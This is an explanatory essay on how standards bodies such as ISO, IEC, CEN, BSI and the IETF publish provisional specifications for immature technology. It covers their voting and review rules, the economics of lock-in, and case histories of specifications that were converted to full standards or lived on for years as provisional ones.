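# How standards bodies use provisional specifications for immature technology

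## What is a provisional specification?

A provisional specification is a document that a standards body publishes for use while the technology it covers is still developing. The body expects to revise it later, convert it into a full standard or withdraw it. Names for these documents include Technical Specification, Publicly Available Specification, workshop agreement, trial-use standard and interim guidance, and the rules for each differ. In each case, the publisher accepts less agreement or less evidence so that it can publish sooner. Standards bodies have faced the question in many older fields, and now face it with AI, of whether publishing early helps people in a young field learn or locks in their first guesses.

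A standards body brings together companies, researchers, public authorities and other interested parties to write technical documents by a defined procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do this internationally, and their members are national organisations. Their European counterparts are CEN and, for electrical engineering, CENELEC. The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the United Kingdom in all four.

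These bodies share a definition of a standard, which BSI's *Principles of PAS standardization* (2022) reproduces from an ISO/IEC guide. A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that is established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. A note to the definition adds that standards build on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". An immature technology has few such results, which makes it difficult to standardise. Standards are voluntary in principle unless a law requires compliance, though BSI acknowledges that a customer's contract can make compliance a commercial necessity.

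### Consensus and the full procedure

ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. They published its 21st edition on 1 July 2026, and it came into force on 5 October (ISO/IEC, 2026). Earlier editions had separate supplements for ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 works on AI. The new edition replaces them all (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

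The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It need not be unanimous. The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists. If someone maintains an objection, the committee's leaders first ask whether an important part of the affected interests supports it. If not, they record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. If the chair is still in doubt, a two-thirds vote can carry the draft forward.

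The national bodies that have committed to participate actively in a committee are called "P-members", and their votes count most. A full standard starts when a P-member or another entitled party proposes a new project. The members normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal, and at least four or five P-members, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work. A working group then writes a working draft.

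Once the working group agrees on its text, the committee circulates it as a committee draft for at least eight weeks. National bodies mainly debate the technical content at this stage. The committee has to respond to every comment, and further drafts may follow until the chair finds consensus. The chair may also skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree. At the enquiry stage, every national body, whether or not it sits on the committee, gets 12 weeks to vote. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. If it passes without needing technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise, the revised text usually goes out as a final draft for another six-week vote under the same two tests.

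The default voting and comment periods on this route total 38 weeks, not including time spent drafting or settling disputes. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that has not reached its final approval stage within 36 months, though a project for an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

A committee that finds a technology too immature for the full standards procedure can register a preliminary work item, which lets it study the subject for up to two years without setting target dates or publishing anything. Provisional specifications are an intermediate option between a preliminary work item and the full procedure.

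### The lighter documents

A committee may publish a Technical Specification (TS) when the subject is "still under development", when a draft standard has failed its enquiry or approval vote, or when the members cannot settle the technical issues in time. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether the technology was unsettled or the committee could not agree.

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need. A committee either writes it as a forerunner to a full standard or adopts a document that an outside organisation has already published. Until October 2026, a committee could also turn a failed draft standard into a PAS. ISO announced the end of that option in the circular *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), so a failed draft must now become a Technical Specification (TS), go back for more work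 or be abandoned.

Both documents may contain normative provisions, which a user must satisfy to claim conformity, but a Technical Report (TR) may not. A TR contains survey results, a description of the state of the art or the reasoning behind a standard's requirements, so it is more a companion to provisional specifications than one itself.

An International Workshop Agreement (IWA) is developed in a workshop instead of a committee. Anyone can propose one to the management board of ISO or IEC, and any organisation can register for the workshop without being appointed by its national body. The organisers must announce the workshop at least 90 days ahead. The chair judges consensus by the usual definition, but only among the participants, and no national ballot follows. Affected parties have eight weeks to appeal, for instance because they think the agreement harms safety or health.

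The table sets these rules side by side, as ISO/IEC laid them down in the 2026 edition, with the full standard for comparison.

| Document | When it may be used | May it set requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Competing documents on the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The committee's main product | Yes | 12-week enquiry, then a 6-week final vote where needed: two-thirds of P-members voting in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | A TS or PAS may not conflict with it |
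| Technical Specification | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard has failed | Yes | 8-week ballot: two-thirds of P-members voting | Allowed, if they conflict with no International Standard |
| Publicly Available Specification | Urgent market need | Yes | 8-week ballot: simple majority of P-members voting | Allowed, on the same condition |
| Technical Report | Background information, or the rationale for a standard | No, nor recommendations or permissions | 8-week ballot: simple majority of P-members voting | No specific rule |
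| International Workshop Agreement | A proposer persuades the management board that the subject has global interest | The workshop decides on its content | No ballot: the chair finds consensus among participants | Allowed |

If twenty P-members vote and nobody else does, a full standard needs 15 votes in favour, because a sixth vote against would exceed the permitted quarter. A TS needs 14 and a PAS needs 11. (Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes without technical comments.) A TS therefore needs almost as much support as a full standard at the final vote. It mostly saves the committee rounds of procedure, since one eight-week ballot replaces the enquiry and the final vote, and the committee draft becomes optional. With default periods, this cuts the 38 weeks to 20. A PAS, by contrast, can be published even if nine of the twenty vote against it with technical comments.

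Two Technical Specifications may describe different technical solutions to the same problem, and both may carry the ISO or IEC name, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. This is important in an immature field because a committee can publish without first choosing one solution. A Publicly Available Specification or an International Workshop Agreement can last at most six years, while a Technical Specification has no fixed limit.

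CEN and CENELEC publish a similar range of documents, including their own workshop agreement (CWA), with tighter limits. Their national members must adopt every European Standard, which *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) gives as one reason why a European Standard may suit an unstable technology badly. Members do not have to adopt a CWA. But a CWA cannot cover safety, which CEN and CENELEC define broadly enough to include harm from accidents, foreseeable misuse and defective design. It can cover security after a risk analysis. The quickest European document therefore cannot address the safety questions on which people most often want quick guidance about a hazardous technology.

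Other publishers have equivalents outside this family:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, publishes Experimental documents that describe a protocol for people to try, outside its standards track.
- Some bodies, among them the engineers' association IEEE, issue trial-use standards for a limited period and collect comments from users before deciding on a full version.
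- Public agencies issue interim guidance when people need instructions before the evidence is complete, usually on the agency's own authority and without a ballot of members.

Provisional specifications are a small part of what standards bodies publish. In 2024 CEN published 948 European Standards, 61 Technical Specifications and 27 workshop agreements. The number of Technical Specifications varies a lot from year to year, and fell from 146 in 2022 to 36 in 2023.

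### Three meanings of PAS

The abbreviation PAS is especially confusing because it has stood for two kinds of document and one procedure.

The ISO/IEC document is the one in the table: a committee of national bodies approves it by simple majority.

A BSI PAS starts with a sponsor, often a company, trade body or government department, that signs a contract with BSI and pays for the work. A technical author does most of the drafting. BSI picks a steering group that should represent the affected interests. The group has to reach consensus on the text, by the same ISO/IEC definition, both before and after a public consultation of about four weeks. BSI's *Guide to participating in the development of a PAS* gives the expected time as 12 months or less, compared with 18 months for a British Standard and three years for a European or international one. BSI attributes the difference to the dedicated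 project manager and the hired author, but acknowledges that some projects overrun.

Sponsorship raises a worry about who controls the content. The sponsor proposes the scope and signs off the draft at several points, including before publication, but it discusses the text on the same footing as everyone else and has no veto if the steering group disagrees with it. Sponsors have occasionally withdrawn over a lack of consensus, after which BSI may finish the document alone, drop it, or leave the sponsor to publish it privately. BSI calls the finished document a standard, but states in the foreword that it is "not to be regarded as a British Standard". BSI lists testing the value or validity of a particular approach among the document's purposes, which is among the plainest statements of the provisional idea by any standards body.

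The third meaning of "PAS" was a route to full standardisation. ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023) set out a "PAS Transposition Process", which let an approved outside organisation, such as an industry consortium, put its published specification to a vote in JTC 1. If the vote succeeded, the specification became an International Standard. A specification that had "gone through the PAS process" at JTC 1 was therefore a full standard, while one published as an ISO/IEC PAS was provisional.

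Rossi explains that since October 2026 a single Adoption Process has replaced both the JTC 1 route and the older fast-track procedure. An outside organisation can ask a committee to accept it as a Recognized Submitter, a status that requires a two-thirds vote and initially lasts two years. For each document, the committee then votes on whether to begin adoption, again by two-thirds, and the text goes through the same 12-week enquiry, under the same two tests, as a draft written within the committee. The process is for finished texts, so adoption stops if the comments show that the document needs immediate technical changes. The text can then continue only through the ordinary procedure, and only if the submitter had allowed for that. An outside specification can therefore still enter ISO and IEC either as a PAS, which needs a simple majority and has a limited life, or as a full standard,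 which needs the full vote.

### How long the documents take

According to CEN and CENELEC, a Technical Specification takes an average of about 24 months to develop, and a workshop agreement takes 10 to 12 months. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* gives drafting times for European Standards in 2024. An ordinary standard took 2.6 years if it began in Europe and 2.7 years if it built on ISO or IEC work. Harmonised standards took 3.1 and 4.4 years respectively.

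On these numbers, a Technical Specification (TS) arrives only about seven months before an ordinary European Standard. This fits the voting rules at ISO and IEC, where a TS needs nearly as much agreement as a full standard. A workshop agreement is much faster because it involves far fewer people. These averages compare documents on different subjects, and a committee may choose a TS precisely because the topic is hard. *Improving the EN Development Process* describes how CEN and CENELEC are cutting voting and administrative stages for full standards. Their listed reforms also include new "agile" documents for emerging fields.

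Much larger figures circulate in European politics. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found an average of 6.1 years, and speakers in the European Parliament mentioned eight in March 2026. The 6.1 years apply to harmonised standards and cover more than the writing of them. Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024) defines a harmonised standard as a European Standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request, for the application of EU harmonisation law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a product or service that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The definition excludes Technical Specifications and workshop agreements, which the Regulation classes as other "deliverables".

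In *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), CEN and CENELEC reply to the criticism by pointing out that the Commission counts the time from when it begins preparing the request until citation. Preparing and adopting the request took 1.7 years on average, during which the standards bodies could not start drafting. Submission and citation took another 1.2 years, which leaves about 3.2 years for drafting, roughly half of the total.

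CEN and CENELEC have an interest in this division because they are defending themselves against a charge of slowness, but the 6.1-year total and the times for the request and for citation come from the Commission's own evaluation. Their explanation for the slower drafting of harmonised standards is less well supported. They blame the extra checks, in which consultants review drafts for the Commission and send them back for further rounds. Those checks surely take time, but people also fight harder over harmonised standards because they carry legal weight, so some of the gap might remain without the consultants. Either way, it is fairer to compare a Technical Specification's (TS) 24 months with the 2.6 or 2.7 years of an ordinary European Standard. Comparing it with 6.1 years makes a TS look far quicker than it is, because that total includes the request and citation, which a TS doesn't need.

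## Why publish a specification before the technology has settled?

Publishing early gives people more time to use a specification, which helps if the content is sound and hurts if it isn't. People who follow the same specification can connect their products, compare results and write contracts without negotiating every term again. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, argues that well-timed standards help young industries by giving them "a trusted and reliable basis for interoperability". NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, warns that poor standards can "entrench inferior technologies". Economists have explained how that might happen, mostly by studying markets where people settled on a common design without a committee.

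### How an early choice can outlast its reasons

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to a machine that Christopher Sholes developed from 1867. The metal arms carrying the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and the typist could not see the printing point, so a jam could spoil a line before anyone noticed. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Remington, the gun maker that took over manufacturing in 1873, finished the layout within months.

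At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters with QWERTY keyboards. Rival machines soon appeared without the type arms that made the layout necessary. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

David attributes the standardization on QWERTY to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. A typewriter was more valuable to an employer if typists already knew its layout, and learning a layout was more valuable if offices used it, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made QWERTY a better choice for the next person. Manufacturers adapted to typists because changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining typists was expensive. David concludes that competition "drove the industry prematurely into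 standardization on the wrong system".

A committee can rewrite a clause fairly easily, but the change can be harder for the specification's users, who may have trained staff, signed contracts and obtained certificates under the old version.

W. Brian Arthur generalized the argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a made-up example, design A is worth 8 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while design B starts at 5 and gains 2. The first user picks A. The second compares 9 with 5 and also picks A, as does everyone after that. Each user chooses the better option available at the time, but after ten adoptions A is worth 18 to the next user, while B would have been worth 25 if the same ten people had chosen it.

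If people's tastes differ, chance matters too. David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour, so that an early run of red makes later reds more likely. If this feedback is strong enough, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, but nobody can predict which. Expectations can also decide the result, since people may choose a system only because they think others will. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse the outcome.

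In these models, an intervention has the most influence when few people have chosen a technology, which is when a standards body would publish a provisional specification. Endorsement by ISO or IEC might strongly affect what people choose, so publishing early could steer a field in a good or bad direction with unusually little effort.

### Why users may stay with a worse design

People can also stay with an old standard even when they would all gain by leaving it together. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, a firm that switches alone loses compatibility with everyone else. If all the firms want the new standard and know that the others do too, they switch, because the first to move can count on the rest to follow. But if firms are unsure what the others want, they may all be willing to follow and unwilling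 to go first, so none of them switches. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

A standards committee can help by letting firms tell each other what they would do. But when a changeover has to be gradual, the first firms to switch still bear most of the temporary incompatibility. A new standard can also be adopted too easily, stranding people who invested in the old one.

The Arpanet, the US research network that preceded the internet, replaced its original protocol, NCP, with TCP/IP in January 1983. In *Interview of Dave Clark* (Pelkey, 2010), David Clark, then the internet's chief protocol architect, said users mostly accepted the reasons for switching, but their attitude was "I just wish I didn't have to do it this year". The organisers had started the process about three years earlier, and Clark recalled that "we had to legislate it". The US defence research agency also paid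 people to write TCP/IP software for many operating systems. Most applications moved without much difficulty, except email, which the engineers were redesigning at the same time.

So a determined authority can overcome inertia, but a body that publishes voluntary documents usually cannot set a deadline or pay for the work, as the Arpanet's sponsor could.

### The gap between research and investment

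If early choices are so influential, a standards body needs to know when to make them. A popular answer is "the apocalypse of the two elephants", a graph from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks, in a passage that Campus Degrees' *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014) reproduces. The graph plots activity in a new subject over time, with one hump for research and a later one for corporate investment. The humps are the elephants, and committees should write standards in the trough between them. If they write before the research is finished, they may not understand the subject and will produce bad standards. If they write after companies have invested in different approaches, the companies will ignore the result. When the trough is very short, committees have too little time to avoid both problems.

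Tanenbaum credits the picture to Clark, but Clark's MIT page, *David Clark*, lists the phrase with the comment "I never said that". Clark did speak of elephants to the internet's engineers in 1992. According to *Internet architecture* (Bradner, 2006), those were "distant elephants", problems such as security and addressing that the engineers needed to deal with before they arrived. The timing theory is therefore best attributed to Tanenbaum.

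His evidence is the failure of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of network protocols that ISO developed and that many experts in the late 1980s expected to take over. By the time OSI appeared, universities widely used TCP/IP and vendors had cautiously begun to sell it. The vendors did not want to support a second set of protocols until they had to. No company went first because each was waiting for another to do so, as in Farrell and Saloner's model.

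Tanenbaum also blames OSI's technology, implementations and politics, so we cannot tell from this case how much the timing mattered. The trough between research and investment is also much easier to identify in hindsight, and some fields may not have one, because companies invest heavily while the basic research continues. A committee in such a field would have to write its standard either too early or too late. Standards bodies try to avoid that choice with provisional specifications, which they publish early and correct later.

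### The objection that lock-in is rare

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the keyboard story and the theory economists built on it. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls David's article the "paradigm case" for this kind of theory, so its accuracy matters. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past influences the future, since some things are durable, but they reject the stronger claim that people become stuck with choices that are "no longer appropriate".

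Much of the dispute concerns a rival keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that these experiments were badly controlled, and cited a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration that found no case for retraining typists. If Dvorak's layout was not clearly better, QWERTY's survival does not show lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when a better design is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch.

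Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for the effect in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no examples of people staying with an inferior product. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This is evidence against the idea that a head start alone can trap people. It is less informative about fields where users have spent years on training and certification, which are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

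David had said that the keyboard story was only an illustration and did not establish "how much of the world works this way". *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) complicates the story further, finding that the layout was about as good a solution as its designers could have managed in 1873 to a "serious but transient problem". On that account, QWERTY was a sensible design that outlived the jams it was meant to prevent. A provisional specification could also outlast the problem it was written to solve, even if its writers did excellent work with what they knew.

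The best reply to Liebowitz and Margolis, to my mind the one that bears most on standards bodies, concerns when the choice is made.

If a better practice would be worth 40 to its users but switching to it would cost them 50, staying put is sensible, and Liebowitz and Margolis would see no inefficiency that anyone could have profitably fixed. But a committee that has not yet published might, by waiting, spare users both the worse practice and the cost of leaving it. Rival designs are also hard to compare after the fact, because the losing design never gets the years of improvement that the winner does. Still, their objection means that anyone who says a specification locked in a bad practice has to name the better one and show that it was better.

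### Can a published specification be reversible?

*The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001) defends publishing in stages by comparing it to buying a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a price fixed today. The holder gains if the share rises but loses only the price of the option if it falls, so options are worth more when the future is less certain. The paper treats the IETF's "proposed standard", an early stage on its standards track, as a similar option, because people can implement several proposals and the community can carry forward the ones that succeed. Email shows why this might be useful. Demand for email was easy to predict, but experts expected a suite called X.400 to meet it, and the internet's own email standards won instead.

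They also recommend dividing a standard into modules. In a simple model they borrow from work on computer design, splitting a system into *j* independent parts multiplies its value by the square root of *j*, before subtracting the cost of the split. Nine modules would be worth three times as much as one block, because designers can keep each improvement and discard each failure separately. A committee could publish its vocabulary apart from its test methods, so that a bad test would not force it to reopen the definitions.

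The analogy only partly fits immature technology. Gaynor and Bradner's model covers uncertainty about what the market will want, but explicitly leaves out uncertainty about the technology itself. Their approach also requires rival proposals to choose from, and although ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications, a committee may well publish only one.

A more basic objection is that a standards body can withdraw a provisional specification more easily than users can abandon what they built on it. Companies need something to design and buy against, and if only one specification exists, they will use it even if it is marked provisional. Web developers, for instance, came to rely on browser features whose names carried a prefix marking them as experimental. Products built on a specification remain in use after it expires. Labelling a specification "provisional" makes a commitment reversible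 only if people respond by investing less, or by investing in ways they can easily undo.

Waiting to publish has disadvantages too. In their survey of switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer list "wait-and-see" among the ways coordination fails, alongside mistakes and splintering. They also discuss the option value of waiting, which lets people choose later with better information. But a committee benefits from waiting only if the field does not settle on one company's private practice in the meantime.

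### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose a common specification is worth 10 a year to its users and the full standard is three years away. Publishing now would therefore gain them 30. Suppose also that the content has a 0.4 probability of proving wrong, in which case users must pay to switch. The committee should publish if the gain is more than 0.4 times the switching cost.

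| Switching cost | Expected loss | Gain from coordination | Net result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | +10 | Publish |
| 75 | 30 | 30 | 0 | Break-even |
| 150 | 60 | 30 | −30 | Wait |

Every row has the same technical content and chance of error. The switching cost might rise from 50 to 150 because companies that certify products against the specification would later have to replace their audits, certificates and contract terms. A committee that doubts a specification's content might therefore do better to publish it without a certification scheme than to withhold it.

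The model leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that users switch once they learn of the error. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a researcher's online notebook, gives the usual condition: people have no reason to leave the old technology unless the discounted gain exceeds the switching cost. If the better practice were worth only 100, users facing a cost of 150 would stay and forgo the 100. The expected loss would be 40 instead of 60, which is still a reason to wait, but the bad practice would survive.
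- It gives no value to learning. If three years of use produced evidence worth 20 to the authors of the full standard, the gain would be 50 and the break-even switching cost would rise to 125.
- It counts no harm from following wrong content before anyone discovers the error. For a safety specification, that harm could exceed every other number in the table.
- It adds up gains and losses without asking who bears them. The companies that benefit from an early specification may not be the people whom a bad one injures.
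- It treats waiting as free of switching costs. If an informal practice would spread anyway, users may have to pay to abandon that one instead.

People can rarely estimate these quantities well beforehand, so the model is more useful for identifying which facts would change the decision than for producing an answer.

### How to judge the cases

A provisional specification sped up learning if people's use of it produced evidence and that evidence changed the text. Use means building, measuring or managing something by following the document. Comments from people who had only read the draft do not count, because a committee can collect those without publishing anything for use. The evidence might change the provisional text itself or the full standard that replaced it. These criteria will miss some learning, since a trial can also confirm that the original text was right. But the text may also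 have stayed the same because nobody checked it, so anyone claiming confirmation needs a record of what people tested and found.

Showing lock-in also requires showing that people knew of a better practice and that switching costs kept them from adopting it. Long use is not enough, because a specification may last for decades simply by being good. A better practice may also fail to spread because users have not heard of it or have sound reasons to doubt it. The keyboard story is a doubtful example of lock-in because the evidence for Dvorak's superiority is weak. The Arpanet's old protocol does not qualify because its users did switch, though grudgingly.

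The same document can meet the tests for both learning and lock-in, for example if early use improved most of its clauses while certification kept the rest from changing. Fast publication alone is not evidence of either. A committee can publish in ten months and get no feedback from users, or publish so quickly that nobody has yet invested enough to be locked in.

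## What becomes of provisional specifications after publication?

After publishing a provisional specification, a committee can convert it into a full standard, confirm it unchanged, revise it under the same label or withdraw it. Occasionally an industry publishes the text elsewhere under its own name. The case for publishing early depends on someone later correcting the document, so it matters how often each outcome occurs. The rules are easy to look up, but counts of what committees actually did are much harder to find.

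### Review and expiry at ISO and IEC

Under the 2026 Directives, ISO/IEC automatically withdraw any PAS that its committee has not converted within six years. Under the 2017 edition, a PAS initially lasted at most three years and could be extended once by up to three more, so the committee had to make a decision by the three-year mark. The new edition doesn't require a decision before six years unless the committee chooses an earlier date.

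To meet the deadline, the committee only has to convert the PAS into "another type of document". A TS qualifies and never expires, so a PAS without enough support to become a full standard can remain provisional indefinitely as a TS, provided it gets the larger majority that a TS needs.

The rules used to push committees to convert a TS into an International Standard. Under both the 2014 and 2017 editions of the Directives, a committee had to review each TS within three years of publication, re-examine why it had settled for a TS, and "if possible" reach the agreement needed to replace it with an International Standard. Between those editions, ISO and IEC changed only one detail in the clauses on publishing and reviewing a TS, giving a committee's secretariat 16 weeks instead of four months to submit an approved draft.

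In its supplement, ISO (2018) recommended that committees confirm a Technical Specification (TS) only once and keep it for no more than six years, the same figures as in 2014. The same table set a firm limit of one confirmation for a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). At IEC, each committee agreed on a review date before publication. An OECD account of ISO's practice describes the reviews as mandatory, with ballots sent out in batches four times a year. If a committee's secretariat failed to start the review of a TS, ISO's central office could start it.

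In 2026, ISO and IEC put Technical Specifications (TS) under the same maintenance rules as full standards. Every document now has a "stability date", the year until which its committee expects to leave it unchanged.

| Rule for a TS | ISO's rules before October 2026 | 2026 Directives |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Within 3 years | Before the stability date, at most 5 years away for a first edition |
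| Number of confirmations | One recommended | Unlimited |
| Maximum life | 6 years recommended | None |
| Length of each confirmation | Next review within 3 years | Up to 12 years |
| Purpose of the review | To replace the TS with an International Standard if possible | To check that the document is still relevant and fit for purpose |
| Conversion | One of four options at the review | A type of revision, which needs a two-thirds vote to begin |

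Suppose a committee publishes a TS in 2027 and always acts as late as the rules allow. Under the old rules, it would have reviewed the document by 2030 and, if it followed ISO's recommendation, converted or withdrawn it by 2033. Under the new rules, the first review is due before the end of 2032, and a single confirmation could then extend the document to 2044.

The new rules also make it easier to keep the provisional label than to drop it. Conversion needs a two-thirds vote to begin and then goes through the ordinary drafting and voting stages. The maintenance clause requires only a committee decision for confirmation and specifies no special majority.

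The change can reasonably be defended. The 12 years are a maximum, and committees are supposed to set the date by how mature the subject is. They can also revise or withdraw a document at any time. Users get a date they can plan around. The old limit was only a recommendation and may have had little effect, as the food safety case below suggests. But committees can now go much longer without asking why a document is not yet a full standard, a question the old rules made them ask every few years.

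Between reviews, committees can correct an error that might lead to unsafe use, but they cannot update information that has gone out of date. They can also amend part of a TS while leaving the rest closed to comment, which they cannot do with a PAS. Under the 2026 edition's procedure for "clarifications", a testing laboratory or certification body can ask what a clause means, and the responsible group has four weeks to respond once it accepts the request. The answer cannot change the requirements, but the committee must consider it at the next review. This may be one of the more useful parts of the new rules for a young technology, because it gives the committee a written record of where people had trouble following the text.

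### The IETF's maturity ladder

The IETF made the provisional stage part of every standard. RFC 2026, published in 1996 in the IETF's Request for Comments series, set out three levels. A protocol entered as a Proposed Standard. After at least six months, it could become a Draft Standard if at least two independent implementations worked together and people had enough successful experience running them. After at least four more months and much more use, it could become an Internet Standard.

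RFC 2026, edited by Bradner, told implementers to treat Proposed Standards as "immature specifications". It encouraged them to build the protocols so the IETF could find faults, but advised against deploying them anywhere that could not tolerate disruption. The IETF's steering group was also supposed to review any document that stayed at the same level, below the top one, for two years, and every year after that.

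Companies deployed Proposed Standards despite their provisional status, and most of the documents never advanced past the first level. Once a protocol worked on the live internet, its authors had little to gain from moving it to the next level, and doing so required paperwork. A standard also could not normally depend on a document at a lower level, so one neglected protocol could hold back every document that depended on it.

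HTTP/1.1, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, became a full standard by an especially unusual route. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in January 1997 and promoted it to Draft Standard in 1999. A rewritten version went back to Proposed Standard in 2014 because the IETF had since abolished the middle level. It became an Internet Standard in June 2022, 25 years after it first appeared and after people had built most of the web on it.

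At that point the IETF had numbered its full standards only up to 99, but it had thousands of Proposed Standards. That gap is too large for promotion to have been the usual outcome. The two figures do not give a conversion rate, however, because one number can cover several documents, and many Proposed Standards are new versions of older ones, so some protocols are counted more than once.

Russ Housley, Dave Crocker and Eric Burger tried to fix the IETF's standards track in RFC 6410 (2011). They merged the top two levels, so that a Proposed Standard could become an Internet Standard after six months. To advance, it needed two independent implementations that worked together, wide deployment, no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with the others, and no unused features that made it much harder to build. If the technology was patented, at least two parties must have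 obtained licences separately. The new rules also let an Internet Standard cite a Proposed Standard freely, because the old restriction had been a major cause of specifications failing to advance.

The IETF also dropped the two-year review, acknowledging that the reviews had not taken place and that nobody had noticed any ill effects. It had kept the rule for 15 years while holding almost no reviews, so the ISO and IEC rules may not describe what their committees do either.

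In 2014 Olaf Kolkman, Bradner and Sean Turner rewrote the description of a Proposed Standard in RFC 7127, replacing a warning that Bradner had written in 1996. Because Proposed Standards were rarely promoted, the steering group had been reviewing each one as though there would be no later review. The documents were therefore much more mature than the 1996 text suggested, and in the new description they are considered good enough to deploy on the internet.

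Because users treated Proposed Standards as final, reviewers began to do so too, and the first stage became slower and more demanding. This makes Gaynor and Bradner's comparison of a Proposed Standard to a cheap option less apt. The IETF still has its Experimental category for trials that take little effort, and some of these trials have led to standards-track documents, as its experiment with international email addresses did.

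The IETF can learn from a specification without promoting it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has had four main versions, in 1999, 2006, 2008 and 2018, and the IETF published every one as a Proposed Standard. Each replaced its predecessor, partly to deal with weaknesses that researchers had found, so the lack of promotions does not reflect two decades of revision.

### Two long-lived Technical Specifications

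Technical Specifications can last just as long, and many companies have been certified to some of them. The best-known of these is probably ISO/TS 16949, on quality management for car parts. American, German, French and Italian carmakers each used to have their own quality rules, and a supplier that sold to more than one of them might need several audits. The International Automotive Task Force (IATF), a group of carmakers and trade associations, worked with ISO's quality committee on a common set, which ISO published in 1999.

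Quality management in car factories was not an immature technology, so the Technical Specification (TS) label here is better explained by which parties had to agree than by a lack of technical knowledge.

Carmakers required their suppliers to be certified. When the American scheme, QS-9000, lapsed in December 2006, its suppliers were left with ISO/TS 16949. ISO's annual survey counted more than 60,000 certificates by the end of 2015. ISO had published new editions in 2002 and 2009, each after a revision of ISO 9001, the general quality standard on which the specification was built. Both editions lasted about seven years, and the second exceeded the six-year maximum that ISO recommended at the time.

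ISO/TS 16949 never became an International Standard. In October 2016 the IATF published the next version itself, as IATF 16949, and in September 2018 it stopped recognising certificates to the old one. Tens of thousands of suppliers had less than two years to change over, and they managed it because their customers insisted, much as the Arpanet's sponsor had insisted on TCP/IP. The large installed base did not prevent the change, but suppliers had to bear much of the cost of the carmakers' decision.

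The food safety case ended in conversion, but it took a long time. ISO 22000, a 2005 standard for managing food safety, was fairly general about basic hygiene, such as cleaning, pest control and sensible building layout, which a factory needs before it can control anything else. In 2008 BSI published PAS 220, sponsored by Danone, Kraft, Nestlé and Unilever, to fill in the detail for food manufacturers. ISO took over the text with few changes and published it as ISO/TS 22002-1 in December 2009.

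A certification scheme called FSSC 22000 combined ISO 22000 with these hygiene requirements, and large retailers and food companies came to accept its certificates from their suppliers. The scheme grew to cover tens of thousands of sites, including many that were outside food manufacturing and followed sister documents. ISO finally published ISO 22002-1 as a full standard in 2025.

The TS had by then been in force for more than 15 years, over twice the recommended life. This may have been harmless, since rules for cleaning a factory change slowly. The 2025 revision also moved requirements shared by different food sectors into a separate document, ISO 22002-100, to shorten each sector's part. One would expect such a change after experience with several overlapping specifications, but it does not show that factories' results under the old text changed any particular requirement.

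These two prominent survivors don't show what usually happens, because a TS that a committee withdraws after three years leaves no certificates behind and attracts little attention.

### Can anyone measure the conversion rate?

A proper base rate would require knowing what happened to every TS and PAS, including the obscure ones. The best starting point is StanDat, a research database on ISO and its documents. According to the *StanDat Codebook*, the standards data cover 1951 to 2023 and were collected by a program that tried every page number from 1 to 150,000 on ISO's website and saved each document it found, including withdrawn and deleted ones.

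For each document, StanDat records the name, committee, edition, publication date and status. A second dataset gives the date of each stage in the document's life. Since ISO puts "TS" or "PAS" in the name, a researcher could identify the provisional specifications and calculate how long each stayed in force before ISO withdrew it. The researcher could also compare committees, for instance to see whether Technical Specifications on nanotechnology last longer than those on software.

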